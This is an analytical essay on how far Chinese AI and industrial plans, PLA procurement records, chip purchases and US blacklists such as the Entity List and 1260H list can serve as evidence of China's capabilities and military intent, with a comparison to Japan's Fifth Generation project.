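Provincial targets show how far official goals can exceed the money behind them. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020. Zeng added up the targets of the 11 provincial-level governments, out of 31, that had published one and got 344 billion. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion would have been enough by themselves. Provincial officials can easily announce high targets, which may help their provinces win companies and central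 funds. Meanwhile, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019.

Central ministries also compete. Four agencies wanted control of AI policy, and the 2017 plan put its implementation office inside the science ministry. Two of the plan's translators describe it as the work of a "waning" ministry that wanted to stay relevant (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). Creemers compares the plan to a child's list for Santa and thinks its drafters included some phrases only to placate other parts of the bureaucracy. An analyst who bases a judgement on one phrase therefore risks mistaking a compromise between ministries for a leader's intention.

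Creemers also warns against dismissing the plan, because officials had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. Zeng goes further than his evidence allows when he infers from the lack of coordination that China's AI is much less threatening than outsiders think. Companies that compete for customers and subsidies can build good technology without direction from Beijing, and an army can then buy it.

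### What four plans contain about defence

Made in China 2025 covers ten sectors, including aviation and space equipment, advanced ships, and information technology. The State Council presented a competitive manufacturing industry as a way to guarantee national security, and called for joint civilian and military research on dual-use technologies. But the Green Book's targets are mostly about market share, domestic sourcing and developing particular products.

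The 2017 plan contains more about defence. The State Council listed national defence among the fields where AI should be widely used by 2025, and it made military-civil fusion in AI one of the plan's six main tasks. The single paragraph on that task calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for technology to move both ways between civilian and military users. It does not mention any particular weapon, opponent or sum of money.

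The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), known in English as AI Plus, focuses on getting people to use AI. Its six priority fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation, and do not include defence. It calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The sentence that sets these targets does not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or machines, so officials will have some freedom in deciding whether they have met them.

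The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, covers civilian and military matters in separate parts. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee told the planners to carry out AI Plus in full and to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. In the part on the armed forces, it called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat forces and of ways to counter them. That instruction is better evidence of military intent than anything in AI Plus because it is explicitly addressed to the military.

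Local governments have already begun to set their own targets under the new five-year plan. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target and calls for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030. That is more than the national AI target for 2020, though the two categories may not cover the same companies.

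The PLA has its own development plans, most of which are secret. China's civilian plans are therefore weak evidence of how much the PLA spends on AI, and the absence of defence from AI Plus does not show that the PLA has lost interest in AI.

### One sentence in Chinese and English

US intelligence agencies have repeatedly given 2030 as the year by which China wants to lead in AI. The date matches the last of three stages in State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). By 2020 China's AI was to keep pace with the world's most advanced; by 2025 some of its technologies and applications were to be world-leading; and by 2030 its AI as a whole was to reach that level, at which point China would:

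成为世界主要人工智能创新中心

The words mean "become" (成为), "world" (世界), "main" or "major" (主要), "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) and "innovation centre" (创新中心). Chinese has no word for "a" or "the", and its nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural. The phrase can therefore mean that China will become either one of the world's major AI innovation centres or the main one.

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which many English-language writers have relied on, gives China's goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The characters translated as "the world's primary", 世界主要, also appear near the beginning of the plan, before the words for "developed countries", where the translators wrote "the world's major developed countries". If they had used "major" in both places, the English would give the goal as becoming "a major AI innovation centre", which several countries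 could be at once, whereas only one can be primary.

Chinese state sources do not settle which translation is right, because their own English wording varies. The government's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (State Council, 2017), uses "a global innovation center", which is weaker than either translation. The state broadcaster's report, *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), uses "premier", which is at least as strong as "primary". The state news agency's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (Xinhua, 2024) uses both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center". Outside state media, Mcdonald's version for the Associated Press was "a principal world center".

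"A major centre" is probably the better translation, because the drafters could have used an unambiguous word for first place, such as 首要 (foremost) or 第一 (first), but did not. "Primary" is still defensible because 主要 sometimes refers to a single thing, as in party theory, where the 主要矛盾 is the one principal contradiction of a historical period.

Other passages in the plan are more openly competitive. The State Council wrote of building a first-mover advantage, occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology and leading the world in new trends. It never named the United States, but it admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

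ODNI (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy "designed to displace the United States" as the most influential AI power. A year later, it wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". US agencies thus replaced the Chinese plan's goal of becoming an innovation centre, a place for research, with influence and leadership, which are forms of power. They also presented a goal China had set for itself as an aim to displace the United States.

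The 2017 plan alone does not justify that step. The stronger translation does imply an aim to overtake the United States, since China would have to do so to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, but the weaker translation does not. Even the stronger translation does not show that displacing the United States is the purpose of the strategy, as "designed to" implies, rather than just a result of its success.

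The agencies did not identify their sources, and they may have secret evidence of what Chinese leaders want. Other public evidence includes Zeng's quotation of Xi Jinping, China's leader, calling AI an important "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The published record supports the judgment that China wants world-leading AI by 2030 and would probably like to be ahead of the United States. Saying that China "almost certainly" has a strategy of displacement is too strong unless the secret evidence is good.

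Americans read the plan as a challenge well before these assessments. Within seven months of its release, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States in AI, and senior US military leaders had used it as evidence that their country was falling behind, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The plan was evidence that China was trying to catch up, but it could not show how fast China was doing so, and it listed many areas in which China was still behind.

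Translation problems affect other parts of the plan too. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". Commenting on fortyeridania's LessWrong post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Wei Dai pointed out that DigiChina's translation used "security" throughout the section on supervising AI, and offered a new translation that mostly uses "safety". The choice of word can make the same rules look like measures against foreign enemies or like precautions against accidents.

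DigiChina's English translation of the passage on defence is less alarming than the original. The translators wrote that China should encourage "people's scientific research forces" to take part in defence projects, but the Chinese term, 民口, refers to the civilian sector. The State Council was therefore asking China's strongest civilian research organisations to work on military AI. This instruction is more relevant to the dual-use argument than the sentence about an innovation centre, although American officials have quoted it much less.

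### Targets and results

The deadlines for several of these plans have passed, so their accuracy as forecasts can be checked. The table gives the main targets for AI, chips and electric vehicles.

| Target | Deadline | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2020 | 40–160 billion, with most estimates well below 150 billion | Several research institutes, cited by Zeng |
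| Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | 2025 | More than 1,200 billion (forecast made in December 2025) | An institute under China's industry ministry |
| Core AI industry above 1,000 billion yuan | 2030 | Passed in 2025, by the same count | The same institute |
| Half of chips from domestic suppliers | 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 | Blaugher and colleagues |
| Half of chipmaking equipment from domestic suppliers | 2020 | 16% in late 2024 | Blaugher and colleagues |
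| More than 14% of the global chip market | 2020 | 11% of value added in 2022 | Blaugher and colleagues |
| 3 million electric and hybrid plug-in vehicles sold a year | 2025 | About 12.9 million in 2024 | China's carmakers' association |

The AI figures seem to show China missing one target, perhaps narrowly, and then far exceeding the next. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reports the institute's forecast, which is three times the target for that year. One estimate for 2019 was only 57 billion yuan, so reaching the forecast would mean growth of about 66% a year for six years. The boom in generative AI explains some of that, but different institutes made the two estimates, and the "core" AI industry has no fixed definition. A company that makes smart speakers might be counted in one survey and not in another.

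Companies also have reasons to call themselves AI companies. Zeng cites a claim by the consultancy Deloitte that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, having adopted the label to get subsidies. That range is too rough to treat as a measurement, but it suggests that a target for the size of an industry partly rewards relabelling, which would make the 2025 figure a poor guide to what Chinese AI can do.

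China missed the chip targets by a wide margin, but the targets were unusual. According to Blaugher and colleagues, the Green Book set explicit goals for domestic supply and market share in other sectors, but for chips it gave a baseline projection, which they treat as a goal. The semiconductor analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey had found that this projection relied on "highly questionable assumptions". The global result is also not quite comparable with its target, because a country that does much of the lower-value work, such as packaging chips, gets a smaller share of value added than of output.

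US export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, too late to explain why China missed the 2020 targets, though they probably delayed its progress afterwards. Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese manufacturers to supply only about 30% of the country's chips by the end of 2025.

Yet China's chip industry grew substantially even as it missed its targets. Its share of world capacity for older logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. In early 2024 the state-owned chipmaker SMIC became the world's third-largest contract manufacturer by revenue, with 6% of the market. State-led investment exceeded $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside to encourage chip production under its CHIPS and Science Act. An analyst would have judged the effort a failure from the targets alone, and might have expected much more growth from the spending alone.

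Electric vehicles are the best example of a plan that China fulfilled, though that judgment depends on when it is made and whether the target is annual sales or total vehicles. In 2017 Mcdonald used electric cars as an example of mixed success, because the government had announced in 2009 that it wanted annual sales of 5 million by 2020, and sales in 2016 were just over 300,000. China sold about 1.4 million in 2020, far below that target. But a 2012 State Council plan set the goal as 5 million vehicles in total by 2020, and China had about 4.9 million on its roads at the end of that year. Annual sales passed 5 million in 2022, so anyone who had concluded in 2017 that Chinese plans for electric cars were mostly talk would soon have been wrong.

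Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its Made in China 2025 goals in about half of the sectors: electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space equipment. The official list has ten sectors and combines space with aviation, where the results were mixed. The staff study assesses twelve fields separately, and five successes out of twelve is 42%. The share is near half either way, but grouping the fields slightly differently changes it by several percentage points.

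Other evaluators used different measures and reached different conclusions. An academic quoted in *Made in China 2025*, published by the Beijing business school CKGSB, estimates that China met 60–70% of the original targets. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the consultancy Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, instead assessed dependence on imports and foreign companies, global competitiveness and technological leadership. A year later, Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* summarized the findings, saying that outcomes had tracked the plan's ambitions "to a striking degree". According to NBC Connecticut, the European Chamber of Commerce in China found that the country had missed several key targets but had become a direct competitor to European and American manufacturers in many fields.

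These verdicts are compatible because China missed many of its numerical targets but still became much stronger in most of the industries it had chosen. The plan was a fairly good guide to which industries would improve, but a poor guide to how much they would improve by a given year. An analyst who treated each sector's goals as a forecast in 2015 would have been right about half the time, which intelligence agencies call a "roughly even chance" on their scale.

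Meeting a target also doesn't prove that the plan caused the result. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015, thanks to earlier state support, and the advisers had based many targets on existing market trends. Blaugher and colleagues find that China did best where it had consistent state support, complete domestic supply chains or large economies of scale. It did worst where a few foreign companies had the essential know-how, as in aircraft and advanced chips. That pattern should make analysts more cautious about plans for cutting-edge chips than about plans for batteries, even when officials announce both with equal confidence.

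### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Americans had once before treated an Asian rival's computer plan as a forecast. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which were supposed to reason by logic, understand ordinary speech and draw on large stores of expert knowledge. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, and the big Japanese electronics companies lent it engineers.

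The plan alarmed people abroad because MITI had a good record. Between 1976 and 1980 it had organised a joint research programme on chip manufacturing, and Japanese companies later overtook American ones in memory chips. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry, and urged the United States to respond. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the kind of AI Japan was pursuing. He had also helped found companies that sold it, so he stood to gain from greater public investment.

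In response to Japan's project, about a dozen American companies formed a joint research venture, MCC, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had been director of the National Security Agency. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such ventures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency promised a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a naval battle. Although Japan was an ally and its project was civilian, the project helped to justify an American military programme.

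Japan's forecast was mostly wrong. ICOT's researchers achieved part of the project's technical plan by building working parallel computers and writing new programming languages for them. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialised reasoning machines, and programs based on logical rules could not handle everyday language. When the project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent more than 50 billion yen, MITI offered the software free to anyone. The Strategic Computing Initiative also failed to produce the promised intelligent machines, but it paid for useful work on parallel computing.

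The Japanese case shows that a sincere, well-funded and competent government can still choose the wrong technology. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right about Japan's intentions, and Japan did commit money and engineers. But they wrongly treated the technical plan as likely to work, though few people at the time could have known that it would not.

Japan's Fifth Generation project relied on one institute, ICOT, pursuing a single approach to computing, whereas China's plans cover whole industries and leave companies to choose their methods. When one approach to AI fails, a Chinese company can switch to another and still help meet the national target. China's home market is also much bigger than Japan's was. The Japanese project shows why a plan should not be taken as a forecast, but it is weak evidence that China's plans will fail in the same way.

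### Plans as evidence of intent

China's national plans affect where resources go. Provinces, banks and companies treat them as a signal of what Beijing will support, and the $150 billion for chips is hard to explain without a lasting political priority. A government that wants to know which Chinese industries will receive subsidies over the next five years therefore has good reason to read the plans closely. This is a stronger argument for using the plans as evidence than the claim that they come true, because it holds even for sectors where China missed its targets.

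How often officials mention a plan is a poor measure of their commitment to it. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, once discussed Made in China 2025 six days a week on average, according to The Wire China. After complaints from abroad, the government played the plan down but kept spending on the same industries.

Plans are much weaker evidence of an intention to attack. Most governments want an advanced chip industry, and many want AI in their armed forces. The State Council wrote in 2017 that major developed countries were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and gave this as a reason for China to do the same. A country that feared attack and a country that planned one could both have written the passage on command decisions and defence equipment. To tell them apart, an analyst would need evidence about particular operations,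 such as exercises, deployments or orders to commanders.

The plans are somewhat better evidence that China wants to use civilian AI for military purposes, because the State Council asked for exactly that in 2017. But a request in a plan may produce nothing, as the provinces' AI targets show. The evidence is stronger when a named university or company signs a contract with the PLA, delivers a product and trains soldiers to use it.

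## How civilian companies and research are judged to serve China's military

When American officials say that a Chinese company serves the PLA, they usually cite military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking its civilian and military sectors. The policy shows what Beijing wants companies to do, but evidence of what they actually do comes mainly from the PLA's published purchasing records and from lawsuits in which Chinese companies have forced the Pentagon to defend its claims about them.

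### The policy

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the arms industry more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. Whereas Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, Xi wants the two sectors to strengthen each other and the PLA to be able to draw on private companies and civilian universities.

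Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. They speak instead of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a wider concept that also includes infrastructure and wartime mobilisation. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the change are unclear and think the goals for the defence industry are the same. One possible reason is that the old term had become a liability abroad, because the United States restricts companies for taking part in military-civil fusion.

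The Pentagon's China report lists several channels through which military-civil fusion is supposed to work, including conferences, investment funds, industry associations, laboratories and industrial parks. These channels bring companies and military buyers together, but a company can use one without ever selling anything to the PLA. Beijing Magicode, a software company in a military-civil fusion park in the capital, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. Another company in the same park may have moved there for a subsidy.

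### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The best public measure of fusion in AI comes from the PLA's contract notices. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. They counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for these contracts and 1,560 that had won at least one. They looked up the owners, age and location of the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

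| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Newer private vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The 410 is an estimate based on the average contract and the 21% of state companies' notices that gave no price.)

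Private vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most, 92, followed by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military radars, with 90. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only private vendor with at least 20.

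The companies that McFaul and colleagues call "nontraditional vendors" are private, but not necessarily civilian. The category includes any company that does not report state ownership on its website. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, is better described as a young arms maker than as a civilian company drawn into military work. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. It makes a combat drone that the PLA has flown around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden's example shows that the PLA will now buy a complete weapon from a company outside the state sector, which it had hardly ever done before.

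The civilian universities are a clearer case of civilian research serving the military. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps uncrewed platforms interpret their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities for their defence ties, had classed East China Normal as low risk. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the institute had rated 14 as medium or low risk and had not rated another eight. A foreign university that relied on these ratings to choose its partners would therefore have missed some of the PLA's suppliers. However, a handful of contracts at a large university doesn't mean most of its laboratories work for the PLA.

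The notices leave out the PLA's secret contracts, which probably include many of the most important systems. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years. That is small next to China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year, but it does not show that the PLA spends little on AI. The table also leaves out about 44% of the contracts because McFaul and colleagues did not classify organisations that won only one. A notice does not show whether the supplier delivered a working product, let alone whether soldiers used it.

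It is also hard to tell whether the PLA is buying more AI. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%), and their value rose by 12.5%. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and the PLA may have published more of its contracts.

McFaul and colleagues do not claim that military-civil fusion caused the pattern. Two-thirds of the private vendors were founded after 2010, when Beijing was encouraging private companies to bid for military work and China's technology industry was also growing very quickly. Under any policy, an army buying AI would have found many more private sellers in 2023 than in 2005.

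Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) goes well beyond the study. It quotes the finding that most of the private vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions, and concludes that China is "working to trick consumers around the world" into buying products that strengthen its military. But the lack of sanctions reflects American officials' decisions and is not evidence of what the vendors or Beijing intended. Many of the vendors openly advertise their military products. The Pentagon also wants more start-ups among its suppliers, and McFaul and colleagues took the term "nontraditional vendor" from a Pentagon advisory board.

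Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report from the think tank CNAS, that fusion was less complete than Americans often assumed. In their view, Beijing was pushing the policy because the military and civilian sectors were still far apart, and private companies that wanted military work faced entrenched state-owned competitors and heavy bureaucracy. Later contract data support their argument for large weapons and high-value contracts, where state companies still dominate. The argument looks weaker for software and small drones, where hundreds of private companies now win contracts.

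A good reply to Kania and Laskai is that the number of companies working for the PLA today matters less than the number that could refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the party can pressure a company's owners in many ways. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the PLA could get help from most Chinese AI companies in a crisis. Showing that a particular company is helping now takes other evidence, which the contract notices can provide.

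### What the PLA asks for

The PLA often publishes a request for proposals before it awards a contract, and the request describes what a unit wants in more detail than the later award notice. Requests are better evidence of military intent than a national plan, because they come from particular units with their own tasks. They are weaker evidence of capability than contracts, since a unit can ask for something that nobody can supply.

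Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. They found that the PLA wanted AI to combine data from many sensors and help officers decide faster. According to CSET's summary of the study, some units asked for systems that would use public information to advise on strategy, and others wanted help with tactical decisions such as choosing targets. The researchers later described requests for AI to track ships and control uncrewed combat vehicles, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

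Several requests mention DeepSeek's open-weight models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give these examples from 2025 and other years:

- a system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images
- a command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles
- a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions
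- a system for propaganda and "psychological attack".

McFaul and Bresnick cite such requests to argue that US chip controls can weaken the PLA even if it never buys an American chip. China's best models come from commercial laboratories, and DeepSeek and others trained theirs on US-designed chips. If the laboratories have fewer chips, their models will improve more slowly, and so will the military systems built on them.

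Chip controls could slow DeepSeek, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would still have the models that Americans publish. The controls therefore hurt the PLA only to the extent that Chinese models serve its purposes better than these do. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for computers to run "DeepSeek-70B", presumably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by retraining Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with PLA ties had built a military chatbot on an earlier version of Llama.

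A PLA unit or its contractor can download DeepSeek's weights without telling the company, so a request for a DeepSeek model does not show that DeepSeek is working for the PLA. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but the evidence is not public. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided state money to protect its business abroad. It has since held advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed AI fund, according to War on the Rocks, which attributes the change more to a shortage of computing power than to loyalty. If that is right, chip controls have helped push a private company towards state funding.

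### The PLA's demand for Nvidia chips

PLA units have also asked directly for American chips. The laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China. It planned to use them to model how objects appear to infrared and other electromagnetic sensors. Another unit wanted a server with H20s to run simulations. In July 2024, a third asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick say they have found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026.

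These requests contradict Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, who said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. But he was right that the PLA has a reason to avoid them. Many of the documents require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The data company WireScreen found the same demand over a longer period. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when the United States banned the chip's sale to China, but others came later. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for A100-class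 servers that could run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program.

WireScreen's title claims more than its records can prove. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records "do not indicate" whether controlled chips ever reached the military. This caveat is somewhat more credible because The Wire China shares a founder with WireScreen and so has little reason to play down the findings. WireScreen also reports failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, which it takes as signs that the controls have made buying harder without stopping it. That interpretation fits the records well.

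Some buyers disguise their purchases. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the orders would look domestic. It also found suppliers that had changed their names and switched from trading food to selling AI chips on the same day. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says that restricted chips are often hidden in large orders for many products. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. It regards the universities as a channel to the military, though some of them presumably wanted the chips for ordinary research.

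The military orders on record are small compared with the commercial market. The largest order that WireScreen documents is for a cluster of 474 linked computers, for which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology agreed to pay about $55 million. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Secret orders could be much larger. But if the published ones are typical, a limit on the total number of chips China gets will do little to stop the PLA, which could meet its needs with a small fraction of them.

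The US limit on rented computing power has the same problem, because it applies only above 12 million aggregate TPP. Sixteen H100s total about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of that limit. A rule to keep so few chips from a PLA laboratory therefore has to depend on who the customer is. Yet the laboratory may hire a Chinese computing company as an intermediary, as the PLA's logistics force did in a deal worth about $2.8 million, in which case no chips change hands.

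On 18 November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, endorsed the view that the PLA needs American chips. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The commissioners wrote that China was trying to evade export controls to get the semiconductors that "underpin its intelligentization drive", as Stan reports. They judged that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still lagged behind Nvidia's and AMD's, and called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls".

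The purchasing records support the commissioners' claim that the PLA is looking for Nvidia chips, but they are weaker evidence of how much the PLA would gain by getting more. The gap in computing power is between the two countries as a whole, and most of the chips on both sides are used for civilian work. Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) says Reuters identified more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips.

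### The two American lists

The US government keeps two main lists of organisations it associates with China's military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, which began in 1997 with organisations suspected of helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. BIS can now list any foreign organisation it has reason to believe is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to supply that organisation, even with many products that would not otherwise require one.

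A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS added 140 names in December 2024 alone. Some companies are listed for non-military reasons. BIS listed iFlytek in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and iFlytek Digital was later found to be the PLA's most active private AI vendor.

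The Entity List restricts sellers, so its effect depends on whether they know and care who the buyer is. The National University of Defense Technology was added to the list in 2015 and later ordered its $55 million cluster from a Chinese distributor. The list also covers few of the newer suppliers, since the vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions that McFaul and colleagues studied face no US sanctions.

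The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is better known and works differently. Congress required it in Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. A company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and either belongs to the PLA or is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Congress set out several ways to be a contributor, such as:

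- being located in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion zone
- holding a licence for military production
- advertising on a military procurement website
- having ties to the industry ministry, including through research projects
- knowingly receiving state help through science programmes linked to military planning.

None of these requires the Pentagon to show that the company has sold anything to the PLA. The industry ministry oversees much of Chinese manufacturing, from phones to cars, so a large technology company will find it hard to avoid every tie. The definition lets the Pentagon list a company before its products reach the military, which is useful if the aim is prevention. "Chinese military company" is therefore a legal label, and a company on the list may not be an arms supplier.

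The first list under Section 1260H, in June 2021, had 47 names. The list grew to 134 names in 2025 and 188 on 8 June 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). Part of the growth comes from naming subsidiaries separately. Only 17 of the 65 names added in June 2026 were new stand-alone companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). These included Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026) reports that China and several of the companies rejected the allegations.

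The case against these companies varies in strength. According to McFaul and Bresnick, PLA units have asked for Unitree's robotic dogs and Alibaba's models. Both products clearly have military uses, but an army can buy a robot or download a model without the maker's help, so the requests do not establish that either company meant to supply the PLA.

The timing of the list also seems to depend on more than evidence. The Pentagon announced an updated version on 13 February 2026, then withdrew it. The June version was almost identical, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Pentagon gave no official explanation for the delay. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing in May, and Washington may have wanted to avoid a quarrel beforehand.

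Being listed carried no immediate penalty when Congress created the list (Holland & Knight, 2026), but later laws added penalties. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has generally been barred from signing contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Gottlieb expects this to have limited immediate effect because of the kind of companies on the list (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). The Pentagon is also barred from hiring contractors that use the same lobbyists as a listed company. For a company such as Alibaba, the greater harm is probably to its reputation with investors and customers.

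### Xiaomi, Hesai and DJI in court

Several Chinese companies have made the Pentagon explain in court why it linked them to China's military, and the phone maker Xiaomi was among the first. In January 2021 the Pentagon named Xiaomi a Chinese military company under an older law, part of the defence act for 1999, a designation that would soon have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI, which it considered essential to modern military operations, and on a state award Xiaomi's founder had won for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

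In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended Xiaomi's designation. He noted that 5G and AI were quickly becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi two months later. The case was close to a direct test of the argument that a company belongs with the military just because the military could use its technology, and Contreras found that argument far too weak.

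Xiaomi's victory helped later companies less than they had hoped, because Section 1260H gave the Pentagon a broader definition. In January 2024, the Pentagon listed Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes lidar, a laser sensor that helps cars judge distances. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon dropped its original grounds and relisted the company on new ones. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing in July 2025.

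Friedman ruled against DJI, the world's largest drone maker, two months later. He rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons, including the claim that the Communist Party controlled the company. But he accepted that DJI had received state help as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that can bring tax breaks and subsidies. He also found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry because its drones have real military uses, and he considered DJI's ban on customers using them in war irrelevant. DJI replied that the one ground he had upheld would fit many companies that the Pentagon had never listed.

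Courts review such decisions under a lenient standard called "substantial evidence". The Pentagon needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion, which can be less than it would need to show that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Friedman could therefore uphold both listings without deciding that the Pentagon was probably right. A conclusion that meets this standard might still be "unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

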